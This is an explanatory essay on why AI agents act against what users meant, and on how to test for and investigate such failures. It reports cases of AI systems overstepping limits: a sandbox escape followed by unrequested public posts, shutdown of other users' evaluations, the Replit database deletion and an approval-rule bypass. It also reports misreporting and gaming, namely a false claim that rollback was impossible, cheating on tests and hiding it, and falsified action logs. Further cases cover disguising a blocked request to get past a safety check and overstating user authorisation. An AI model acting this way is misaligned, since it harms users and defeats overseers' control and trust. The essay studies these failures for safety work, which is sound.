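In another case, a simulated user in a safety test told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox, a computer with restricted access to the outside world, and to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic interprets the posts as an attempt to demonstrate success.

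Here the model understood the instruction well enough to carry it out in full. Its mistake was the extra step of making a security weakness public, which nothing in the request could be misread as asking for. A person given the same test would probably have realised that the researcher wanted to hear about the weakness privately.

### Scope read too widely

Sometimes an agent identifies the right task but does too much of it. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who wanted a minimal change to a database to allow one column to be left empty. The agent expanded this into a full procedure for migrating the database. In other sessions, the agent took a developer's question about the code as permission to edit it.

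*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures reported by users, includes a similar complaint from someone who wanted the agent "to stay in an advisory role" but found it had changed the document. The researchers classed 498 reports, or 7.5%, as actions outside the intended scope of the task. In another 276, the agent took a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking permission. Only 81 reports were about agents that asked when they should have gone ahead. These numbers don't show how often agents should ask, because a user is more likely to report a lost file than an unnecessary question.

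In a more serious case at Anthropic, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation, a test of an AI model, that was running on a shared server and no longer producing useful results. The model did this in a way that stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', even though it had been specifically warned to be careful about this. Anthropic calls the lost evaluations costly but doesn't say how much they cost or how many there were.

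The model may have misread "this evaluation" as "evaluations of this kind". It may instead have understood the request but chosen too broad a command. On many servers, a single command can stop every program whose name contains a certain word, so someone who uses it to stop one evaluation may stop twenty. Or the model may have recognised the danger and gone ahead anyway. Anthropic's wording, that the model "implemented this request in a way that" stopped the others, best fits the second explanation. The exact command and whatever the model wrote before running it would help to decide between the three.

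Anthropic classifies all of these incidents as "reckless" actions but says the word isn't meant to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying, at least loosely, to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. This doesn't establish that the model misunderstood its instructions. When Anthropic analyzed other unwanted actions, it often found internal signs that the model represented them as breaking a rule.

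Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. It changed the training in response and believes the final version is much better, though not completely free of the problem.

### Instructions lost from a long context

A model can use only the instructions in its prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window. When a conversation gets too long, the surrounding software has to remove or summarize the oldest messages. If the worker told her assistant on Monday never to touch the conference folder, that instruction may no longer be in the prompt on Thursday. The model would then follow her latest request without any sign that it conflicts with an earlier one.

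Repeated summaries make this more likely. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a certain instruction, the chance that it survives ten of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. An instruction can also have too little influence on a model's output even though it is still in the prompt, especially if thousands of lines of code separate it from the latest request.

Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of breakdowns to lost context. The true share is uncertain, because a language model assigned the causes and its labels matched those of human experts only 72% of the time. In a single case, a saved copy of the prompt would show whether the instruction was still there when the agent acted. Without one, a suspicion of lost context is hard to confirm, as the best-known case of an agent breaking an instruction illustrates.

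### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. He had declared a "code and action freeze". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had instructed that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

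The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Replit's rollback function worked. The Stack notes that the company's introductory guide already said that a rollback includes changes to the database. Lemkin got his records back. He told Fortune (2025) that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's statement.

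The agent also said it had deleted the database because it "panicked instead of thinking" after some database queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of the actual cause. The agent was confidently wrong about the rollback, and much of its confession repeats Lemkin's question, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" A language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which may not match the calculation that produced the action.

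Lemkin said in a video that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". In The Register's report, the remark follows a description of other errors, such as the agent making up a database of 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin may have been talking about the invented data rather than the deletion.

At least three explanations remain. The freeze may have dropped out of the prompt or had too little influence on the agent's output. The agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. Or it may have interpreted both the freeze and the database correctly and run the command anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and the company responded by automatically separating development and production databases. His description and the company's response make a mix-up between databases plausible,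 but separating them would make sense under any of these explanations.

Lemkin complained afterwards that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and that the agent broke a new one within seconds. The freeze was apparently only an instruction to the model, with nothing in the software to block changes. Replit announced a mode that let users plan with the agent without risking their code. The agent broke an explicit instruction, but nothing in the public record shows that it misunderstood the instruction.

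### Conflicting instructions from different people

An agent may also receive conflicting instructions from two people who both have the right to give them. Suppose the IT department has given the office worker's assistant a standing instruction to keep every file for a year, and the worker asks it to delete last month's drafts. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, whoever gave the other one will think it was misread. In a prompt injection, by contrast, the stranger has no right to instruct the assistant.

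Developers try to settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the people involved. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview gave appropriate weight to instructions from Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products with the model) and users. A ranking helps only if the model can tell who wrote each instruction, and it doesn't help when two colleagues of equal standing want different things done to a shared folder.

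Clear public cases of conflicting instructions are hard to find. Tang and colleagues found inconsistent instructions in only 0.11% of breakdowns and eventually merged that category with underspecified instructions. The figure is weak evidence of how often different people's instructions conflict, because a coding session usually involves one developer and one agent.

In the closest case, one person's task conflicted with an organisation's rule. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, recount that in 2025 somebody assigned Amazon's Kiro agent to fix a bug. Kiro, which had inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. A service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, went down in mainland China for about 13 hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent.

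The agent may have missed an unstated constraint, since "fix this bug" doesn't normally mean "ignore the approval rule". But enforcement of an approval rule should not depend on how an agent interprets its task. The inherited access suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem, and better interpretation alone might not have prevented the outage.

### Rewards that leave out what matters

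Designers can also express an instruction as a reward. Even when the code that calculates it has no errors, the reward may leave out something that matters. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This behaviour is also called reward hacking.

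The standard example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play it. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward because it assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

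The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never needed to finish the race, and it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The following invented numbers show how the score and the race came apart. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and takes two minutes to complete. A boat that hits them all scores 400 points. If one circle in the lagoon takes 7.5 seconds, a boat can complete 16 circles in the same two minutes and score

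16 × 3 × 10 = 480

points. The circling boat has made no progress, but its score is 20% higher. If the game lets it continue, the gap keeps growing, because the racing boat runs out of targets and the circling boat doesn't. Training that increases the score will therefore strengthen the circling and weaken any tendency to race.

Krakovna and colleagues classify the target points as reward shaping, which means giving a system some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. They note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In its simplest form, such a reward for moving from position s to position s' is

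F = Φ(s') − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi) could be the distance the boat has covered along the course. The boat gains 5 points for moving 5 metres forward and loses them if it moves back. Over any closed loop the gains and losses add up to zero, so circling in a lagoon earns nothing. The designer still has to add a reward for finishing.

Other omissions are harder to fix with a formula. In a task described by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. A person told to "put the red block on the blue one" would not think of these as separate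 conditions.

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead of writing the reward by hand, but this can also fail. In another experiment, people judged from camera images whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples from existing lists and from contributions by other researchers. An earlier post by Krakovna, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the list to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not merely a poor solution. The list includes examples from reinforcement learning and from evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by repeatedly varying and selecting them. It shows that the problem occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often, because people contribute striking failures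 and have no reason to send in ordinary successes.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such cases. Let J(π) be the average true value of a strategy π, and J'(π) its average score under the proxy, the stand-in that training actually uses. The proxy is hackable if there are two strategies for which

J'(π₂) > J'(π₁) but J(π₂) < J(π₁)

In CoastRunners, π₁ is racing and π₂ is circling. *SpecBench* (2026), which presents a test of reward hacking in long programming tasks, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy is hackable. If strategies can include any mixture of random choices, a useful proxy is safe only when it ranks all strategies exactly as the true objective does. The proof shows that a bad pair of strategies exists, but not that training will find it, so a weak learner might never discover the lagoon.

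A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there. For example, a boat rewarded only for finishing, on courses where the finish is always at the eastern end, might learn to head east. On a new course with the finish in the west, it would steer skilfully in the wrong direction, although the designer had rewarded the right thing.

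### Specification gaming by current models

The boat's training included nothing about races in general, so it had no way to work out what its designers meant. Current language models are trained on a great deal of text about races, yet they also game their tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests them on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small simulated worlds that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017. Each world has an observed reward that the agent sees and a hidden one that also measures what the designer cares about. Without any training on the tasks, leading models scored well on the observed reward and badly on the hidden one in several worlds.

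In a world that tests whether an agent allows people to interrupt it, some models got a good hidden score only because they had misunderstood how the world worked. The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, by reinforcement learning. These models settled early on a strategy that earned some reward, before they had ever tried the safe one. Using larger models in this range or changing the training method did not solve the problem. The researchers have not yet shown that the result carries over to agents that use tools or write code.

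Other tests are closer to ordinary work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers eight settings, five of which involve no coding. It treats specification gaming by a finished model as a separate question from reward hacking during training, since a developer ultimately needs to know how the finished model behaves.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating on its software tasks from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test software, extracted hidden answers, and tried to conceal what it had done.

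The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR normally estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. An organisation that relied on the higher figure might give the model work that it could not do without cheating.

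Exploiting a bug in a test could be a misreading if the model took a passing score to be all that anyone wanted. Its attempts to hide the exploit are harder to explain that way, because a model that considered the shortcut acceptable would have had no reason to hide it.

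## Testing whether a system acts on what was meant

After an incident, an investigator has to reconstruct what somebody meant, often from a few typed words and a later complaint. A tester can instead settle the meaning in advance by writing a request whose correct result she knows. She then removes an important detail and watches what the system does.

### Building a test

For the office worker's assistant, the full request might be "delete the folder called 'old drafts' and nothing else". A test could go like this:

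1. Run the full request several times. If the assistant often fails even here, it lacks the ability or has a bug, and a vaguer request would reveal little about how it interprets people.
2. Take out the detail that identifies the target, leaving "delete the old drafts".
3. Give the full request to a simulated user, usually another language model, which supplies the missing detail only if the assistant asks for it.
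4. Run the shortened request several times and compare the files left at the end with the files the user wanted to keep.
5. Record whether the assistant worked out the right target, asked about it, or went ahead and deleted the wrong files.

An assistant can also pick the right target by luck, since a random guess between two plausible targets is right half the time. The tester can detect this with two scenarios in which the worker gives the same instruction but means different things. In one, earlier messages show that she means the folder. In the other, they show that she means every draft she hasn't opened for two weeks. An assistant that always picks the folder will fail the second scenario. If the tester deletes the earlier messages from both scenarios, the assistant can reliably pass them only by asking what she means.

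The test also needs requests with nothing missing. Otherwise an assistant that asks a question before every action would get a perfect score.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gives each task one complete version and six incomplete ones, and judges all seven against the same intended result. The incomplete versions leave the goal, the context or a constraint either ambiguous or missing. The examples in this table are invented.

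| Incomplete part | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: the result the user wants | "Sort out the folder 'old drafts'" | "Here is the folder 'old drafts'" |
| Context: the files and facts needed for the work | "Delete the old drafts", when two sets of files fit | "Delete the folder we discussed", with no record of the discussion |
| Constraint: a limit on what the agent may do | "Delete the old drafts but keep the important ones" | "Delete the old drafts", when one of them must stay for legal reasons |

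Average scores can hide how reliable an agent is. *AM-Bench* points out that an agent that succeeds in one of three runs on every task has the same average as one that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and fails the rest. A company could give the second agent only the tasks it handles well, but it could not rely on the first for any task.

### Benchmarks for clarifying questions

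*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki and colleagues (2026), starts with tasks that leading models can usually complete. With full information, the models solve about 85% of the programming tasks within three tries. Trained annotators then remove or obscure three to five critical pieces of information in each task. The agent has a tool called "ask_human", which returns a missing detail only if the question directly targets it, so asking "can you tell me more?" doesn't work.

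Several gaps in one task make the test much harder. If an agent has an 80% chance of noticing each gap and there are four, its chance of noticing them all is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

or about 41%, assuming that the gaps are independent. Elfeki and colleagues took the programming tasks from a newer collection because leading models had memorised many problems in an older one. Memorised answers would be especially misleading here, since a model could fill a gap from memory and appear to have understood the request.

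*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask questions, notes that HiL-Bench penalises both needless questions and failures to ask. A tester can measure both by calculating the percentage of gaps the agent found and the percentage of its questions that were useful. If an agent asks ten questions about a task with four gaps, and three questions each uncover a different gap, it has found 75% of the gaps, but only 30% of its questions were useful. The study also describes LHAW, a benchmark with 285 incomplete versions of tasks, on which models differed widely in when and how they asked.

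*CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training agents to ask questions about vague instructions, with results on a set of instructions called IN3. The trained agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions. Across all instructions, vague and clear, it was right about whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Both results were the best among the methods compared, but the method's own developers made the comparison. Methods with similar scores on the first measure could still differ substantially on the second. For example, if half the instructions were vague, an agent that always asks would score 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second.

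An agent can also state an assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tests deep research agents, which search many sources and write a long answer. A language model judges whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing missing information. For a written report, a stated assumption may be enough, because the reader can see it and ask for another version. A statement such as "I assumed you meant every draft older than two weeks" is much less useful after the agent has deleted the drafts. A test of an agent that can delete files should therefore record whether it stated the assumption before or after acting on it.

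### Why literal instruction-following is a different test

IFEval, a widely used benchmark, checks whether a model obeys conditions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. A high score shows that the model can follow explicit instructions, but such scoring can reward the wrong behaviour when a request has two meanings. Suppose the worker types "delete the old drafts and reply only with the word 'Done'". An assistant would pass the check if it deleted her current report and replied "Done", but fail if it asked "Do you mean the folder, or every draft you haven't opened recently?"

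Literal tests are still necessary because people also state limits that they expect an agent to obey. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents broke stated rules more often than they misread requests. In its behavioural tests for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic has one score for ignoring limits stated in the prompt and another, "reckless tool-use", for consequential actions that go beyond the user's request and could have side effects that are hard to reverse.

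### Anthropic's tests for destructive actions

Anthropic built a test of whether Claude Mythos Preview would do serious damage to complete a legitimate task. The model takes over partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects. It is under time pressure and can't reach a person for guidance, so the test measures whether it stays within limits it has to work out for itself. Another language model simulates the results of its commands, so no real server or file is at risk.

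A scenario of this kind might give the model a calculation to finish by noon on a shared server whose disk is full. Deleting a colleague's files would free enough space. A run counts as destructive if the model disrupts other users or services without authorisation. It counts as ineffective if the model refuses before establishing that there is a real obstacle, or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. To pass, the model has to investigate and then take only prudent steps, such as clearing its own temporary files.

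Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for a total failure rate of 0.8%. The system card's text gives no figures for older models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a wiki page about the card, reports total failure rates of 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, based on a reading of the card's chart.

The fall from 8.2% to 0.8% therefore covers all failures, including runs in which the model gave up too easily, so it doesn't show that destructive actions became ten times rarer. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview did better than every earlier model on both kinds of failure. If the 8.2% is right, the rate of destructive actions for Opus 4.6 was between 0.3% and 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs. If there were 1,000, 0.3% would be three runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%.

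A second test used real coding sessions from inside Anthropic in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or stopping other programs. Anthropic's researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step, had each model choose the next action, and used a language model to judge whether that action was destructive. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview chose a destructive action in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%.

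These rates are high because every session had already gone wrong once, so they don't show how often either model is destructive in ordinary use. A model may behave differently when it continues another model's work, so Anthropic used sessions from both models. Mythos Preview did better in both sets, but its lead was much larger in one than in the other.

### What a developer's own test can show

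A developer can run old and new models through the same scenarios to get good evidence of whether a change in training helped. It can also examine material that outsiders never see. In an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that the model sometimes silently reinterpreted problems it judged to contain typos, and sometimes made up missing inputs instead of pointing out that they were missing. In an office, these habits would lead to the unannounced guesses that the clarification benchmarks try to detect.

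The tests are a much weaker guide to how much harm a model will do in use. Anthropic found that all the versions of Mythos Preview it used were less risky than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies, but early versions still caused most of the few dozen incidents inside the company. Employees had given the model wider access and supervised it less. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. The company's regular behavioural tests were also poor at imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened.

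A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic showed Opus 4.8 transcripts from its tests and from real use and asked how likely each was to be artificial. The model easily identified scenarios that another AI model had invented, but had more trouble with those that continued real internal sessions in a working copy of a coding environment. This is a reason to put more weight on tests built from real work, although it doesn't prove that the model behaves better when it notices a test. A company that uses an assistant can build such tests from its own logs by copying the files into an isolated folder and shortening requests that employees made.

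### The stated goal as evidence of the real one

A test shows whether a system asked at the right moment, but its designers still need a rule for when it should ask. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proposed a mathematical framework that researchers now call an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to that work and to an earlier version by Fern and colleagues. In this game, a human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ (theta) that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the assistant has to learn about it from what the human says and does.

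The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates it after each thing the human does, a:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

Suppose the assistant initially thinks it equally likely that the worker means the folder "old drafts" or every draft she hasn't opened recently. If she meant the folder, the chance of her typing "delete the old drafts" would be 60%. If she meant the drafts she hasn't opened recently, the chance would be only 20%, because she would more likely have mentioned when she last opened them. Her words therefore raise the odds that she meant the folder to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The assistant then sees that she looked inside that folder a minute ago. If this is ten times as likely when she means the folder, the odds rise to 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 97%.

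The assistant weighs a question like any other move in the game, by its drawbacks and its chance of revealing θ, so it needs no separate rule about when to ask. The hard part is the calculation. Earlier experiments had about ten or fewer reward parameters and used small worlds in which the human wanted to collect lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* uses a world with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which is closer to the variety of things people ask for.

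*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and improve with experience. Its algorithms run quickly and guarantee that, over time, the pair's average reward approaches at least

1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

or about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equation that most computer scientists believe is false. The limit concerns the worst case, and an assistant may do much better on everyday work. But the guarantee also covers the human's side of the game, for which the paper supplies a learning algorithm that no office worker is going to follow.

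The same reasoning applies to a goal that a developer wrote as a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) treats the written reward as a clue to the true one. It assumes that the developer chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the training environment they had in mind. The system infers which possible true rewards would have made this choice sensible, and avoids situations in which those rewards differ greatly.

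Suppose the developer of a file-tidying assistant gives it one point for each deleted file and tries it only on folders of temporary files. The developer may want every file deleted, or may want to keep documents and never have thought of mentioning them. The written reward works equally well in the trial folders either way, so it provides no evidence about documents. If the assistant considers both possibilities equally likely, and deleting a wanted document costs 50 points, the expected value of deleting one is

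0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−50) = −24.5

so it should leave documents alone. If the trial folders had contained documents, the same reward would have meant something different. A developer who wanted to keep them would have seen them disappear and changed the reward, so leaving it unchanged would suggest that they were expendable.

This depends on the developer having chosen the reward well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in training. The method also requires the system to start with a list of possible true rewards and a probability for each. If the developer chose the reward carelessly and never looked at the results, the system will still draw confident conclusions from it about what the developer wanted.

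### When the assistant should ask

With a probability of error and some estimate of the stakes, an assistant can calculate whether to ask. Suppose deleting the right files is worth 10 to the worker, deleting the wrong ones costs her 200, and a question costs her 1. Her answer always leads to the correct action. If p is the probability that the assistant has misread her, acting at once is worth on average

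10 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 10 − 210p

Asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting at once is better only if 10 − 210p is more than 9, which means

p < 1/210 ≈ 0.5%

After both clues, the assistant in the earlier example still had about a 3% chance of being wrong. It should ask, because asking would be worth 9 and acting at once would be worth only about 3.2.

In general, the assistant should act without asking only if its chance of error is below the burden of asking divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The table below shows how much this threshold varies with the circumstances.

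| Situation | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Cost of asking | Act unasked if chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 10 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Permanent deletion, while the worker is giving a talk | 10 | 200 | 5 | 2.4% |
| Files go to a recycle bin | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9.1% |
| The only copy of a client's archive | 10 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.005% |

If the assistant puts the harm of a wrong deletion at 20 instead of 200, its threshold rises to 1/30, or 3.3%, and it will go ahead despite its 3% chance of error. Testers can look for this mistake by keeping the wording of a request fixed and changing only the stakes, for example by making the files the only copies. An assistant that asks equally often in both cases isn't taking the stakes into account.

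### Tired users and misplaced confidence

The calculation treats every question as equally cheap and every answer as correct, but people who get too many questions stop reading them. Let q be the probability that the assistant does the wrong thing even after asking. Asking is then worth 9 − 210q, and it is the better choice only if

p − q > 1/210

A question is worth the interruption only if it reduces the chance of error by at least half a percentage point. If the worker approves everything automatically, the question takes up her time without reducing that chance.

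Asking less often can therefore make an assistant safer. Suppose it takes 200 actions a day and misjudges four of them. If it asks about all 200 and the worker reads only one question in ten, she will catch 0.4 mistakes a day on average. If it asks only about the 20 most doubtful actions, which include three of the mistakes, and she reads every question, she will catch three.

Some questions are also more useful than others. *Asking What Matters* (2026) analyses 700 incomplete programming tasks to find which kinds of information are associated with success. It uses Shapley values, which average the improvement from adding one piece of information over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with no extra information, 40% with an error message, 30% with a description of the expected result, and 60% with both. The error message adds 20 points if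 it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25 points, compared with 15 for the description. If the agent can ask only one question, it should ask for the error message.

The person also has to know the answer. A developer can usually paste an error message but may not know which file contains the fault. Irrelevant or unusable answers take up space in the prompt, and according to *Asking What Matters*, this can cancel out what the agent gained from asking more questions. Timing matters too, because an assistant can't ask which of two folders the worker means until it has looked at the disk and found both.

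Another objection is that p may be wrong. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. If an assistant puts its chance of error at 0.3% when the true figure is 3%, it will act without asking and gain an average of 3.7 instead of 9. Checking such low probabilities takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below 1/210, a tester would need to see no mistakes in about 630 independent cases where the assistant was confident enough to act.

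The assistant may also never have considered the right meaning. If the worker wanted her old drafts moved to an archive, an assistant choosing between two kinds of deletion can become 99% sure of one of them and still be wrong. More evidence won't correct the error while the right meaning is missing from the options it considers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. But a steady rate of questions wears people out, so better estimates of when to ask can't be the only protection.

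### Previews, undo and confirmation

A preview lets the worker check what the assistant will do with a vague request. The assistant shows her a list of the 37 files it would delete, with the four she edited this month at the top, instead of just asking "Are you sure?" She will probably recognise her current report in the list, even if she hadn't foreseen the ambiguity. The software that will delete the files should produce the list, since a description written by the model may not match the command it sends. If the list changes before the deletion starts, her approval should no longer count.

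A recycle bin raises the threshold to 9.1%, so the assistant with a 3% chance of error can go ahead without asking. The bin has to keep files long enough for somebody to notice they are missing, and the assistant should not have permission to empty it. Other actions need a different method. Nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it, but the software can hold it for ten minutes before sending. The software can also save a web page as a private draft until somebody decides to publish it.

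Confirmation is then needed only for the few actions that nobody can undo. The software, rather than the model, should check whether a person has approved the action. While monitoring internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These workarounds and some related problems together made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The model can't extend an approval that the software has recorded for one specific list of files. The same kind of check also limits what an attacker can do through the assistant.

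Software checks can fail as well. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" that blocks some risky actions. It once stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from starting a program with extra permissions. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the request, and auto mode blocked it again. The company says auto mode appears to reduce the risk of such behaviour substantially but doesn't expect it to remove the risk. It urged the outside organisations using Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

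An assistant that works overnight has nobody to ask, but it can still do the reversible parts of the job, prepare the rest and leave a single list for approval in the morning. Before relying on that approval, a company should test whether the people giving it catch mistakes. A tester can add a file that obviously shouldn't be deleted to some of the deletion previews and count how many employees notice it.

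## Deciding which class an incident belongs to

If a file disappears in spite of previews and a recycle bin, the investigator's first job is to save the evidence before anybody restarts or updates the system. She needs:

- the prompt exactly as the model received it, including retrieved documents and summaries of earlier messages
- the model's outputs and, separately, the commands that the operating system carried out
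- the versions and settings of the model, the libraries and the serving software, and the agent's permissions
- a copy of the files as they were before the failure

She should keep the copies where the agent can't write. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors use.

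### Changing one thing at a time

The investigator then repeats the incident in an isolated copy of the system, where another deletion does no harm:

1. Run everything unchanged, to find out how often the failure happens.
2. Remove the suspected hostile content and run it again.
3. Put that content back, correct the suspected code or setting, and run it again.
4. Undo the correction, restate the instruction so that it has only one reading, and run it again.

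For the office worker's lost report, each class predicts a different pattern.

| Change | If the stranger's email was the cause | If the file tool's bug was the cause | If a misreading was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the email | Report survives | Report disappears | Report disappears |
| Correct the file tool | Report disappears | Report survives | Report disappears |
| Type "delete only the folder named 'old drafts'" | Report probably disappears | Report disappears | Report survives |

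A rerun can start partway through. When Anthropic investigated models that had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests, it cut the transcripts short, as in its tests for destructive actions, but also edited what the model had just seen before letting it continue. Starting partway saves time when a run lasts many hours, but a model that restarts in the middle of an attack may continue simply because the attack has already begun. Another model also had to simulate the outside systems' replies, which may have differed from the real ones.

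An edit can change a model's behaviour even when its content is neutral. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack within ten actions in 5.5% of unedited reruns. When the researchers began its reasoning with a neutral statement, it stopped in 14%, although some of that difference may be chance. The investigator should therefore also try replacing the stranger's email with a harmless one of similar length. If the report survives when the email is removed but not when it is replaced, the hostile sentence may not have caused the failure.

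The position of a restated instruction matters too. Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its prompt, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder it never stopped. An investigator who tried only the late position would conclude that clearer wording solves the problem, but the results from the earlier position make that much less certain.

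### How many reruns are enough

A model's output varies from run to run, so a single clean rerun proves little. Suppose the unchanged set-up deletes the report in 12 of 40 runs, or 30%. After removing the email, the investigator runs it once and the report survives. That would have happened 70% of the time anyway. If it survives ten times in a row, the chance of this happening by luck is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

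or about 3%, which is reasonable evidence that the email mattered. Rarer failures need more runs, just as rarely successful attacks do. If the original rate is 5%, the investigator may not reproduce the incident at all, since 20 unchanged runs would contain no failure 36% of the time.

### When several changes each prevent the failure

Suppose an assistant deletes a report after reading a hostile email, and tests show that any one of three changes would have saved the report: removing the email, requiring a person to approve each deletion, or adding a line that tells the assistant to ignore instructions in emails. All three results can be correct, because the deletion needed a hostile email, a model that obeyed it and software that let the command through. It therefore makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

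After finding a change that prevents the failure, the investigator still has to classify it by asking what departed from somebody's reasonable expectations. The stranger planted the sentence on purpose, so the incident is an adversarial compromise. If nobody had promised an approval rule, its absence is a missing safeguard, not a bug. If the company had switched the rule on and a settings mistake disabled it, the incident also includes a software-style fault.

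Two causes can also each be enough to produce the failure alone. If the email orders the assistant to delete "drafts" and the file tool would have deleted that folder anyway, the folder is still deleted when the investigator removes only the email or corrects only the tool. Changing one thing at a time would wrongly rule out both causes, so the investigator has to try combinations. Three suspected causes give 2³ = 8 combinations, or 320 runs at 40 runs each, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that seem most plausible from the logs.

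### Causes that belong to more than one class

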